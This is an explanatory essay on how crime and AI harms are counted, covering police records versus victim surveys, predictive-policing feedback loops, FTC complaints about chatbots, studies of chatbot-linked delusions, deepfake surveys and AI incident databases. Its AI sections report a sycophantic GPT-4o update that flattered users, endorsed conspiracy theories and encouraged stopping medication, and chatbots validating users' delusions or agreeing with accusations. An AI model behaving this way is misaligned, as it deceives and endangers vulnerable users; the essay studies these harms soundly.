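| Burglary | 42% | 41% | 60% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% | – |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | – |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | – |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | – |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | – |
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% | 39% |

The two American columns are a reason to distrust any single year's figures. If both are accurate, the number of robberies reported to the police rose by half, from about 310,000 to 471,000, while reported sexual assaults fell by 40%. In 2024 the government was testing a new questionnaire on half the sample, so the 2024 estimates come from the other half. The crime analyst Asher, in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason for the jump in the reporting rate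 for serious violence. The reporting rate for car theft barely changed, and it is high in both countries.

Insurance is the usual explanation for why victims report car theft. An insurer generally wants a police report before it pays for a stolen car, and the owner would also like the police to find it. Someone who loses a £20 umbrella has neither reason to call. Tapp and Coen list reasons victims give for not reporting a crime, including that they feared reprisal, didn't want to get the offender into trouble, believed the police would not or could not help, or felt the matter was personal or too trivial. Simply Psychology's *Dark Figure of Crime* adds shame. Several of these reasons can apply at once to a woman assaulted by a man she knows, and none of them depends much on how badly he hurt her.

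Police records miss fraud for different reasons. The British survey estimates 4.5 million frauds a year, nearly half of its headline crime total. ONS does not consider police figures a reliable guide to the volume of fraud because many victims never report it. A customer whose bank refunds a fraudulent payment presumably sees little point in reporting it. Other victims never find out that they were defrauded, as Pina-Sánchez and colleagues note.

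Perhaps surprisingly, the police learned of a larger share of domestic violence (65%) than of violence by strangers (51%) in the 2024 American data. Earlier research that Pina-Sánchez and colleagues cite is consistent with this. But these rates cover only violence that victims were willing to describe to an interviewer, and ONS warns that many victims of domestic violence won't do this. Suppose 100 people suffer such violence and 30 go to the police. If those 30 and another 20 tell the interviewer, the calculated reporting rate is 60%, when the true rate is 30%.

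The police don't record every crime reported to them. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) gives the example of Kensington, where middle-class residents tended to report crimes and the police tended to accept their complaints. White working-class residents also reported crimes, but the police often rejected their complaints, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. Police records would therefore understate how much crime white working-class residents and people in racially mixed communities suffered.

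### When records and surveys disagree

Violence in England and Wales is the clearest case of police records and survey estimates moving in opposite directions. The survey estimated 1.5 million incidents in the year to March 2016 and 989,000 in the year to March 2026, a fall of a third. Over roughly the same period, the police recorded large increases in violence. Anyone who saw only the police figures would have concluded that the country was becoming much more dangerous.

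ONS attributes the increases mainly to better recording. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew its accreditation from police crime figures because it found the underlying data might be unreliable. Forces then improved their recording, so they recorded more of the violence that victims reported. In the identity given earlier, the inclusion probability rose faster than the harm rate fell.

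Clarifying a recording rule can quickly change crime counts. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who threatens a shop worker has committed robbery of business property. Recorded offences of that type rose by 91% in a year, which pushed total recorded robbery up by 10% even though robbery of individuals fell by 9%. Police would previously have recorded some of these cases as shoplifting, so the clarification probably also reduced the shoplifting count slightly.

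Surveys can mislead too. The FBI's police figures show car theft falling by nearly 19% in 2024, while the American survey found no significant change. The disagreement is surprising because victims report car theft to the police so reliably. The survey's halved sample is part of the explanation, and timing may also contribute. Interviewers ask about the previous six months and the survey dates each crime by the year of the interview, so the "2024" estimates reach back to July 2023 and a fall in theft would show up late. The next year's results fit the timing explanation. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports a 30% drop in car theft.

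Some apparent disagreements between the two sources are only sampling error. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that violent crime fell by 9.3% in 2025. The victim survey's nearest equivalent, violence excluding simple assault, fell by 25%. Given the published standard errors, and treating the two years as independent samples, the survey is compatible with a fall of about 3% to 47%, which includes the FBI's figure. *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025) stresses the importance of consulting both sources before deciding whether crime has changed.

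A third source, such as hospital admissions, sometimes helps check a trend in police records. Police in England and Wales recorded 8% fewer knife offences in the year to March 2026, and hospitals admitted 5% fewer people for assaults with sharp objects. Hospital admissions don't depend on police recording rules, so the fall in knife crime is probably real.

### Comparing one area with another

Uneven recording distorts comparisons between places as well as between years. Suppose, with invented figures, that Northtown has 100 burglaries per 10,000 homes and Southtown has 50. If the police in both towns record 60% of burglaries, the recorded rates are 60 and 30. The gap shrinks from 50 to 30, but Northtown's recorded rate is still twice Southtown's.

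Pina-Sánchez and colleagues argue that errors in police data mostly work like this, by multiplication:

recorded rate = true rate × error

The error here is the same as the inclusion probability, which is 0.6 in both towns. Many earlier researchers instead assumed that the error is added to the true rate. That would mean the police miss about the same number of crimes in a quiet village as in a busy city centre, which is hard to believe.

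The choice matters when researchers use police figures to study the causes of crime. Suppose each extra percentage point of unemployment really adds ten burglaries for every 10,000 homes. If the police everywhere record 60%, a regression on their figures will find an effect of six. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log(recorded rate) = log(true rate) + log(error)

A constant error now lowers every area's figure by the same amount, so the estimated percentage effect of unemployment is correct. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues show that this simple step can remove the bias in models where crime is the outcome. They do not claim that it does so where crime is the supposed cause, such as in a study of whether burglary makes people afraid to go out.

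Logarithms also can't help if the error varies with the thing under study. If Northtown's police record 40% of its 100 burglaries and Southtown's record 80% of its 50, both towns show 40 and the records hide the difference. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) argues that there is no basis for assuming random error in local crime figures. It cites evidence that police activity may affect residents' willingness to report. A town that hires more officers and wins people's trust could then see recorded burglary rise while actual burglary falls. Researchers who suspect such an error can at least test how far it would change their results, using software that Pina Sanchez, Brunton-Smith and Buil-Gil (2023) provide in *Exploring the Impact of Measurement Error in Police Recorded Crime Rates*.

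### Offences that police find for themselves

Victims and witnesses report about 80% of the crimes reported to the police, and officers at the scene only about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models*. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so the police mostly learn of it by stopping and searching people. They learn of much drunken or disorderly behaviour by being on the street when it happens. If they double their searches in one district, recorded drug offences there may double even if drug use stays the same.

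Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, used drug crimes recorded by the police in Oakland, California, to test what happens when software learns from such records. To estimate independently where people in the city used drugs, they built a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matched the city's demographics, and assigned drug use to it from a national health survey. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many arrests as the areas outside them.

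They then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police forces. The method comes from models of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for the predicted crime rate in square *n* of a city grid at time *t*:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

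Here μₙ is the square's baseline rate, and the sum runs over the crimes already recorded there, at times tᵢ. Each one raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then fades at a speed set by ω. The formula has no term for race or for how hard the police were looking, so a square with many searches and a square with many drug users can receive the same forecast.

For every day of 2011, Lum and Isaac noted which squares the algorithm would have marked for extra patrols. Most were squares already over-represented in the arrest data. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

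That result doesn't require patrols to influence the data. Lum and Isaac also ran a second simulation in which patrols did. Whenever the algorithm sent officers to a square, the simulation added 20% to the crimes observed there and used the new total in the next day's forecast. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and the rest kept widening, compared with a run without the extra crimes. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows that a feedback loop can arise but not how strong it would be in a real city.

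PredPol's main objection was that it did not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive told Mic, in *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that the company left out drug offences because officers can enforce those laws selectively. Oakland also did not use PredPol. Brantingham and colleagues add that most place-based systems rely on crimes the public reports, such as burglary, so any feedback loop would send patrols to places where residents are asking for help.

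They also had evidence from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, picked by either the algorithm or a human analyst, with the choice between the two made at random. The ethnic mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the analyst's. Arrests and recorded crime in the target areas both roughly doubled on the algorithm's days. Arrests per crime stayed level in two divisions and fell in the third.

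Two of the three authors co-founded PredPol, which is a reason for caution, though they disclose this and are frank about the trial's limits. The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it would have found no difference if both sent officers to the same over-policed districts. It did not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, and its forecasts covered only burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham and colleagues concede that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system instead uses arrests or discretionary offences, as in Lum and Isaac's simulation.

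The objection therefore shows that the Oakland study does not accurately describe PredPol's product, but it does not refute the study's point about arrest data. Reports from the public are not neutral either, since Lum and Isaac had already noted that they vary with a community's trust in the police. The Markup (2021) found few independent checks, because the companies had not released their raw data. Further simulations may not settle much either. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, had to assume that the police database contained every crime, and it warns that the direction of the bias could reverse over a longer run.

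### What surveys miss

Victim surveys don't cover homicide, because the victims can't be interviewed, or crimes without a specific victim, such as drug possession. In England and Wales, the ONS prefers police data for homicide. It also prefers police data for robbery, because so few people in the survey sample have been robbed that the estimate fluctuates from year to year.

Many living victims are never interviewed. The American survey excludes children under 12, and the main British estimates exclude anyone under 16. Both surveys select households, so they leave out people sleeping rough. The British one also omits prisons, care homes, student halls, tourists and businesses. These gaps help explain why police in England and Wales recorded about 1.3 million violent offences in the year to March 2026, more than the 989,000 incidents the survey estimated. Police figures include children and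 people in institutions, as well as hundreds of thousands of domestic offences of a kind that victims often conceal from interviewers. For violence, the survey is the better guide to the trend, but its estimate is not an upper limit on the total.

For domestic abuse and sexual offences, the British survey publishes the share of people affected, which makes repeated victimisation easy to miss. A woman whose partner attacks her thirty times in a year counts the same as a man who is attacked once. In the BBC's *One in eight women assaulted, abused or stalked, ONS says*, a charity's head of research objects that this understates the difference between women and men, because women suffer more repeat abuse.

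Victim surveys are also limited by what people remember. Biderman observed in 1967 that being a victim of crime is infrequent and usually not very memorable. People forget minor thefts, or mistakenly place an old one within the period the interviewer asks about. The wording of the questions affects how much they recall and are willing to tell. The size of this effect could be measured when the United States changed its questionnaire in 2024, because the government assigned households at random to the old or the new version, so both groups described the same country over the same period.

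| Crime, US, 2024 | Old questionnaire | New questionnaire | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 561,000 | 911,000 | +62% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 841,000 | 1,191,000 | +42% |
| Simple assault | 4,127,000 | 5,373,000 | +30% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 1,610,000 | 1,868,000 | +16% |
| Robbery | 642,000 | 626,000 | −2% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,342,000 | 1,297,000 | −3% |

Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* that the new questionnaire generally raises counts most for crimes that people tend not to report to the police. Car theft is a puzzling exception. Surveys, like police records, miss some crimes, and how much they miss varies by type of crime.

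Finally, a random sample stays random only if the people selected answer. According to *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (Lohr, 2025), about 49% of those selected for the American survey responded in 2024. In 2025, 53% of households took part and 78% of the people in them gave interviews, for an overall response rate of roughly 41%. The published margins of error don't account for how the other 59% might differ from those who responded.

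### Police records, surveys and AI

AI companies' logs of flagged conversations are something like police records. When a company's classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless, flags a request for help with a scam, the company logs the flag. A company that lowers the threshold for a flag will record more scams, just as the British police recorded more violence. A population survey of AI harm would be the equivalent of the victim survey, since it could reach people who had never complained to anyone.

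Police records and AI classifiers are less alike in how they miss harm. Police patrol only some streets, while a classifier can check every conversation. But the classifier will still miss any kind of harm that its developers did not train it to recognise, wherever that harm occurs. If the company retrains it only on conversations it has already flagged, something like the Oakland loop could follow.

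A survey of AI harm would also face problems that a crime survey mostly avoids. People know when someone has burgled their home, but applicants refused by a credit model may not know the model exists, so asking them would reveal little. Rare harms would barely appear, since even a full American sample of 240,000 people would include only two or three cases of a harm that affects one person in 100,000 each year. Police and survey interviewers also use roughly the same legal definition of burglary, whereas a company's policy on harmful conversations may bear little relation to what users consider harmful.

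British officials could explain the rise in recorded violence because inspectors examine how police forces record crime and a regulator assesses the resulting statistics. Outsiders rarely have that kind of access to an AI company's logs. If the number of flagged conversations doubled, they would struggle to tell whether users' behavior or the classifier had changed.

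## Reports from users and their families

People harmed by an AI system can complain to a regulator, write to a support group, post on social media or press a report button inside the app. These reports are volunteered, like calls to the police. Researchers have also begun to survey the public about AI harm, as they do about crime. The two methods produce very different results. Complaints to the US consumer regulator are mostly about money and bad service, while two-thirds of people in a British survey said they had encountered online harms that may have involved AI.

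Studies that are all called surveys can use different methods. The consultancy Crest Advisory ran two surveys for the British police on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. For *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes*, it questioned 1,700 people who matched the population of England and Wales by gender, age, ethnicity and region. The other survey was an anonymous form that any adult victim could fill in, advertised in Revenge Porn Helpline's *Have You Been Affected by Sexual/Intimate Deepfakes?*. The police can learn from the form what victims went through, but not how common the abuse is.

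Companies keep the reports that users send through an app, so outsiders mostly study what people send elsewhere.

### Complaints to a regulator

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, stores complaints in a database called Consumer Sentinel, and journalists have obtained several batches through records requests. WIRED obtained 200 complaints that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned subscriptions or poor output. A handful, all filed in March 2025 or later, alleged serious psychological harm.

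Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* describes 93 complaints about ChatGPT from a single year. Some people could not cancel a subscription or had lost money to fake ChatGPT sites. Others blamed bad instructions from ChatGPT for a sick puppy and burning skin. Gizmodo printed eight of the complaints, seven of which allege psychological harm and date from March to July 2025. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and others. Both sets come from the same database and cover similar periods, so adding them would probably count some complaints twice.

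ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 93 complaints is one for every 7.5 million users. Many users live outside the United States and would not think to complain to the FTC. But even if only a tenth were American, the rate would be one complaint per 750,000 American users, and a far larger share than that must have had trouble with a bill.

People's complaints to the FTC also reflect what they think the agency is for. In the raw complaints, published as FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), one customer reports three charges of $55, another reports losing access to documents when a subscription ended, and several object that OpenAI withdrew older models or moved them to a more expensive plan. These losses are easy to complain about because the customer knows which company took the money, has a receipt, and might get a refund.

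Some of the complaints have little to do with AI. One person lost money to a fake hotel-reviewing job run through a website with "openai" in its address. FedScoop also found people complaining about cryptocurrency services they had confused with xAI. A tally of complaints by company would include both.

Several complainants cite the chatbot's own statements as proof of their accusations against OpenAI. One in Pennsylvania says ChatGPT admitted to putting the brand before customers' well-being, and a European complainant says three versions of it "independently confirmed" that OpenAI had stolen their ideas. These statements are poor evidence because a chatbot can't look up OpenAI's motives, and one that tends to agree with users may well admit to whatever they accuse it of. A complainant's distress can be real even if their explanation is wrong.

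A complaint may also name a different harm from the one a clinician would see. One complainant in North Carolina accused OpenAI of stealing more than 240 inventions and a "soulprint". If that person was unwell and ChatGPT had encouraged the belief, the important harm was psychological, but a clerk who sorted the complaint by its wording would file it under intellectual property.

Neither news outlet could verify the complaints, because the FTC had removed the names. The agency doesn't respond to each complaint, but uses them to spot fraud trends and decide where to investigate. Its spokesperson did not tell FedScoop whether the complaints had prompted any inquiry into an AI service. In October 2026, *Scoop* reported that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms (Curi, 2026).

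The dates of a handful of complaints can't show whether ChatGPT became more dangerous in March 2025. It may have, but more people may also have started using it for emotional support, or publicity may have taught them to see their experience as something to report to a regulator, as happens with drugs.

### When public complaints worked

In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) reports that users first complained online that the new version was annoying and made mistakes, then that it encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI had not spotted the problem before release. It had withdrawn the update by 29 April, about a week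 after releasing it.

No other channel for user reports worked nearly as fast. In March, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was having a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. She had looked for a phone number for OpenAI but could not find one. The public learned of her complaint only after Gizmodo's records request. She complained before the April update, so the update can't explain what happened to her son, and withdrawing it may not have removed the cause.

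Dai and colleagues argue that social media reveals only problems suited to going viral. Sycophancy was ideal because it seemed to affect everybody, so users with nothing else in common could confirm each other's experience, and because a single screenshot could be funny or alarming. A fault that affects a small group, or that takes fifty conversations to become visible, makes a dull post. The applicants refused by the credit model in Mengesha and colleagues' example would have only a refusal letter to post.

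Viral posts are also a bad guide to how often something happens. During the GPT-4o episode, some users described their ordinary use, but others tried to provoke the worst answer they could get, with prompts about cartoon characters or monologues by unsavoury fictional ones. The provoked answers were useful as informal testing, but anyone who counted every post as a harm would have mixed them with reports of ordinary use.

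The argument about virality applies to problems that get noticed because a post spreads. Somebody who reads posts systematically can find patterns without any single post going viral. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work on a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An analyst could have seen this increase almost as it happened. But forum posts can't show what share of all users did the same, and the use they described was not necessarily harmful.

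### What users notice and what their families notice

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of volunteered reports about chatbots, compares accounts by users with accounts by people close to them. The accounts came from a web form run by a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026. The form drew 137 responses from users and 100 from relatives, partners and friends. After discarding duplicates and responses that were empty or had very little detail, Morrin and colleagues kept 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. The screening removed 31% of the users' responses but only 10% of the others. If people in a bad state write less coherently, it may have removed some of the worst first-hand cases.

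Pairs of clinicians then read each account and marked every feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. They marked delusions as present in 102 of the 185 accounts, or 55.1%. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47, was a belief that the AI was conscious.

The clinicians often disagreed about what counted as a delusion. They gave the same mark in 70.8% of cases, but some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa removes it:

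κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The first two clinicians' ratings had a kappa of 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 39%. A third clinician had to settle the roughly 54 accounts on which they disagreed. Short accounts written months later often omit how firmly someone held a belief and whether they ever doubted it, so the 55.1% could easily have been several points higher or lower with other raters.

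This figure is a share of the reports to one support group, and Morrin and colleagues warn against reading it as anything else. They present the study as an early search for signs of harm that neither estimates how common these harms are nor proves that chatbots caused them. The respondents chose to write because they believed a chatbot had done harm, nobody could check a diagnosis, and all the accounts were written after the events. Respondents did not all go through the same checklist, so an outcome missing from an account may still have happened. The support group's chief executive co-wrote the study, and two other co-authors receive research funding from OpenAI for separate work.

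The contrast between the two sets of accounts is more informative than the total:

| Feature the clinicians marked as present | Users' own accounts | Accounts by relatives, partners and friends |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| First episode of a new mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
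| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

The gap is 53.9 percentage points for isolation and 37.9 for loss of insight, which means that people no longer recognise they are unwell. Somebody who is certain that a chatbot has woken up and chosen them for a mission has, as far as they can tell, nothing to complain about. They may write in later, once the belief has faded. All eight recoveries in the study come from users' own accounts, while ongoing symptoms appear in 6.3% of those and 26.7% of the others. (The clinicians agreed poorly about recovery, with a kappa of 0.35, so the eight are a rough count.)

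Delusions create a worse problem than ordinary under-reporting, because the symptom itself makes people less likely to report it. Suppose 100 people develop delusions and 60 of them never come to doubt what they believe. A form that only users can fill in will collect reports from at most the other 40. The problem will then look both rarer and milder than it is, because the missing reports are from the people who stayed ill.

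Some of the gaps in the table may come from differences between the forms. The form for relatives and friends included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves, and isolation appeared again in a list of harms to tick. Direct questions like these tend to raise the number of people who mention something. The effect can be large. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7% of users' accounts and 8.9% of relatives' and friends' accounts, but the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. It also had no question that mentioned insight by name, so the 37.9-point gap for insight is better evidence of a real difference in what people notice than the larger gap for isolation.

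The two columns also describe different people. Morrin and colleagues suggest that relatives may write mainly about severe or conspicuous cases, which would widen every gap in the table. But the two groups have almost equal rates of hospital admission, which both a patient and a family would normally know about, so it is harder to explain the whole difference by severity. The users who wrote about themselves were also younger. Twelve of them were under 18, and their median age was 30, against 38 for the people in relatives' accounts.

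Relatives also miss things, because they see a son stop sleeping or a wife move out but rarely read the conversations. That probably explains why only one of their 90 accounts says that the chatbot encouraged harm, compared with 20 of the users' 95. A company that wanted to fix its product would learn more from the users, while the families' accounts would be more useful to a doctor estimating how ill people became.

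Among the 86 accounts that gave a date, most harms began between April and September 2025. Those months include the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI had just given ChatGPT a memory that carried over between conversations. Morrin and colleagues mention both, along with the simpler possibility that more people were using chatbots. The form's opening in August 2025 matters too, because people who found it then or soon after would tend to write about something recent.

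### Asking a sample of the public

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. The survey covered several kinds of online harm. Other surveys have concentrated on sexual deepfakes, including Crest Advisory's survey, *Deepfake Nudes and Young People* (2025) by the child-protection organisation Thorn, and a survey of American teenagers described in Fowler's *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know*.

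| Survey | Sample | Experience it asked about | Share who had it | Share who told someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute | 3,513 UK residents | Online harms that "may have been AI-generated" | 67% | – |
| Crest Advisory | 1,700 people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | Being shown in a sexual or intimate deepfake | 7% | 51% of victims told the police |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20 | Being shown in a deepfake nude | 6% of teens | 34% of victims told a parent |
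| Fowler | 1,314 US teens aged 13–17 | Seeing fake nudes or other sexualised AI images | 44% | 20% of all teens had discussed the issue with a trusted adult |

The 67% figure depends on very inclusive wording. The Ada Lovelace Institute asked about financial fraud or scams, deepfake images or clips, false information, and content that promotes violence, abuse or hate. Somebody who scrolled past an invented headline therefore counts the same as somebody who lost their savings. People also had to judge whether AI was involved, and for each category at least 20% were not sure. The 58% who reported financial fraud may not all have lost money, and AI may not have been involved in every case.

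Crest Advisory asked a much narrower question, but the results are hard to believe. Paul reported for the radio station LBC that 7% of respondents had appeared in a sexual deepfake and that 51% of those had gone to the police. England and Wales have roughly 50 million people aged 16 and over. If both figures held for all of them, there would be 3.5 million victims and about 1.8 million reports to the police. That is nearly twice the 989,000 violent incidents that the national crime survey estimated for a year.

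Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found far fewer victims. Among adults who had seen any deepfake, 14% had seen a sexual one, and 6% of those said it showed themselves. That is 0.8% of adults who had seen a deepfake. The question would miss victims who heard about an image without seeing it, but this can hardly explain an eightfold difference.

A likelier explanation is that a few respondents misread the question or clicked carelessly. Such mistakes matter little when an experience is common, but they can outnumber the true answers when it is rare. If 1% of people had truly appeared in a sexual deepfake and 6% of everyone else ticked the box by mistake, the survey would report about 7%, and six in seven of those answers would be wrong. The 51% would then be unreliable too, because someone clicking at random through a yes-or-no question about going to the police would say yes half the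 time.

The NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025) gives a much lower reporting rate than the survey. Only 4% of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline also reported it to the police. This figure covers all intimate images shared without consent, including real ones, and some people presumably call a helpline because they do not want to involve the police. Neither rate is good enough for estimating the number of victims from police reports. An analyst using the survey would double the number of reports, while one using the helpline figure would multiply it by 25.

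The reasons victims gave for not reporting are easier to believe than the rates. According to Proto Thema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025), victims in Crest Advisory's survey who had not gone to the authorities mentioned shame and doubt that anyone would take them seriously. Those doubts have some foundation, since *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) found that most respondents considered other crimes, such as the theft of a phone, more harmful than a sexual deepfake. Only 14% knew the current law on deepfakes, and people who don't know that something is a crime have little reason to report it to the police.

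Thorn's results show why researchers should ask victims what they did and not rely on what other people say they would do. In *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent, but only 34% of victims had done so. The second figure comes from a small group, at most 72 people (6% of the full sample), but the difference is large and consistent with the other evidence about shame.

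People's willingness to tell someone about harm can also change over time. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), an annual survey of 1,000 people aged 9 to 17, found that children under 13 had become less likely to disclose an online sexual experience or seek help in person. If that decline is real, reports from this age group could fall even if the abuse stayed level or grew.

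### Harms that users do not report

People report a harm most readily when they feel it, when it happens suddenly and when they can name the product responsible. A deleted file meets all three conditions. Discrimination by a scoring model usually meets none of them, and few people would suspect it. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's sample, 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, but 24% had heard of AI that assesses whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits. Few of the 82% who hadn't heard of AI assessing eligibility would blame an algorithm for a lost benefit, whether in a complaint or an interview.

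Harm to people who never used the system is also underreported. A woman shown in a deepfake may not know which tool made it, so she can't name a company in a complaint. Families also suffer when a user becomes absorbed in a chatbot, but users seldom describe this harm. In Morrin and colleagues' study, 11 of the accounts by relatives, partners and friends mentioned divorce and five mentioned loss of child custody. None of the users' own accounts mentioned either.

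Counts of AI harms leave out what people give up to avoid them. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, men were more likely than women to say they had encountered harms that may have involved AI. The institute suggests that women may limit what they post, including photographs of themselves, because they fear becoming targets. A woman who has given up sharing pictures for this reason would still truthfully answer that nobody had made a deepfake of her.

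Users may also welcome what an outsider would call harm. After OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, one user told the FTC of uncontrollable shaking and being unable to eat solid food. The user also reported that their psychiatrist had seen an improvement with GPT-4o's help. This user saw the loss of the chatbot as the harm. A psychologist might worry more about the months in which the user came to depend on it so heavily, but users are unlikely to complain about a dependence they enjoy. The FTC's files contain only the user's view, which isn't enough to determine who is right.

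When a user dies, only other people can report it. Four accounts in Morrin and colleagues' study describe a suicide, all of them second-hand. Someone can write such an account only if they know the person was using a chatbot, suspect a connection and are willing to write about it. Isolation makes each of these less likely. Relatives, partners and friends described isolation in 84.4% of their accounts, but the users in those accounts still had someone close enough to notice.

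## Incident databases built from the news

Newspapers can report harm to people who could not have named a company in a complaint, such as victims of deepfakes. In October 2023, a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned of allegations that students had shared AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, the police investigated, and newspapers as far away as Britain covered the story. The case is now incident 597 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) traced its press coverage in *From Incidents to Insights*, which analysed all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025.

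### From a news story to an entry

An event gets into the AIID when someone submits an article about it through a public web form, which they can do anonymously. An editor checks whether the article describes an alleged harm, or near harm, that involves an AI system. A plausible argument that somebody came to harm is enough. In the Westfield case, the police had recovered no images, but a 14-year-old student said she was one of more than 30 girls whose photos someone had altered. A qualifying article either becomes a new incident or joins the other articles under an existing one. Each incident lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed.

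Researchers can later label incidents by type of harm or cause of failure, but they have often labeled only some of them. When Paeth and colleagues described the AI Incident Database in 2024, it held more than 750 incidents, and annotators had applied its main classification of harms to 214. A chart based on those labels would leave out over two-thirds of the incidents.

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works much like the AIID. Members of the public submit published reports, mostly from the general and trade press, and editors review them.

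The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) does not need anyone to submit anything. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into a cluster. A language model then labels each cluster about AI as an incident, a hazard or neither. (Elsewhere, OECD gives the scale as 150,000 news sources and over a million stories a day, so it is unclear how much news the system searches.)

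AIM processes the news in a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues point out that it may treat two articles about one event as separate events if they appear more than four days apart. Serious cases usually stay in the news longer than that. The Westfield coverage began with the school and the police, then turned to the town council, and later to the student and her mother lobbying in Washington for a new law. The AIID lists all of this under one number, but a system with a four-day window could split it into several entries.

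This splitting probably inflates the counts of some harms much more than others. A delivery robot that knocks over a pedestrian may get a day of coverage and one entry, while a death that leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement can produce a new cluster at each stage. Harms that end up in court may therefore look more common in AIM than they are.

| | AIID | AIAAIC | AIM |
|---|---|---|---|
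| How an event gets in | People submit articles | People submit articles | Software groups articles |
| Who decides whether it counts | Human editors | Human editors | A language model |
| Size | 1,460 incidents (spring 2026) | Hundreds of incidents (2025) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (spring 2026) |
| Likely counting error | Events that no contributor submits | Events that no contributor submits | One event entered several times |

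AIM has about six times as many incidents as the AIID. Some of the gap comes from AIM's wider search and some from duplicates and composite narratives, but the totals don't show how much comes from each. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the method AIM used before November 2024, so a rise in AIM's count that spans that date may partly reflect the change of method.

### A few busy contributors

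By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of them, or 84%, and an unknown number of anonymous people sent the rest. Richards and colleagues found that most people had submitted only one article, while a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors of the database.

The interests of a few editors can create an apparent pattern in the AIID. For example, seven incidents concern police use of ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Police technology makes up a third of the cases in which a government used another organisation's system and harmed the public. Richards and colleagues warn that these numbers may reflect the interests of the small team of editors who submitted many of the reports more than how often police technology goes wrong.

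The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public attention. It ranges from 1 to 58, and the database's founders hoped it would indicate how much interest each incident had attracted. But a single contributor often submits most of the articles about an incident. One contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. A high count may therefore reflect how much time a contributor had rather than how widely the press covered the incident.

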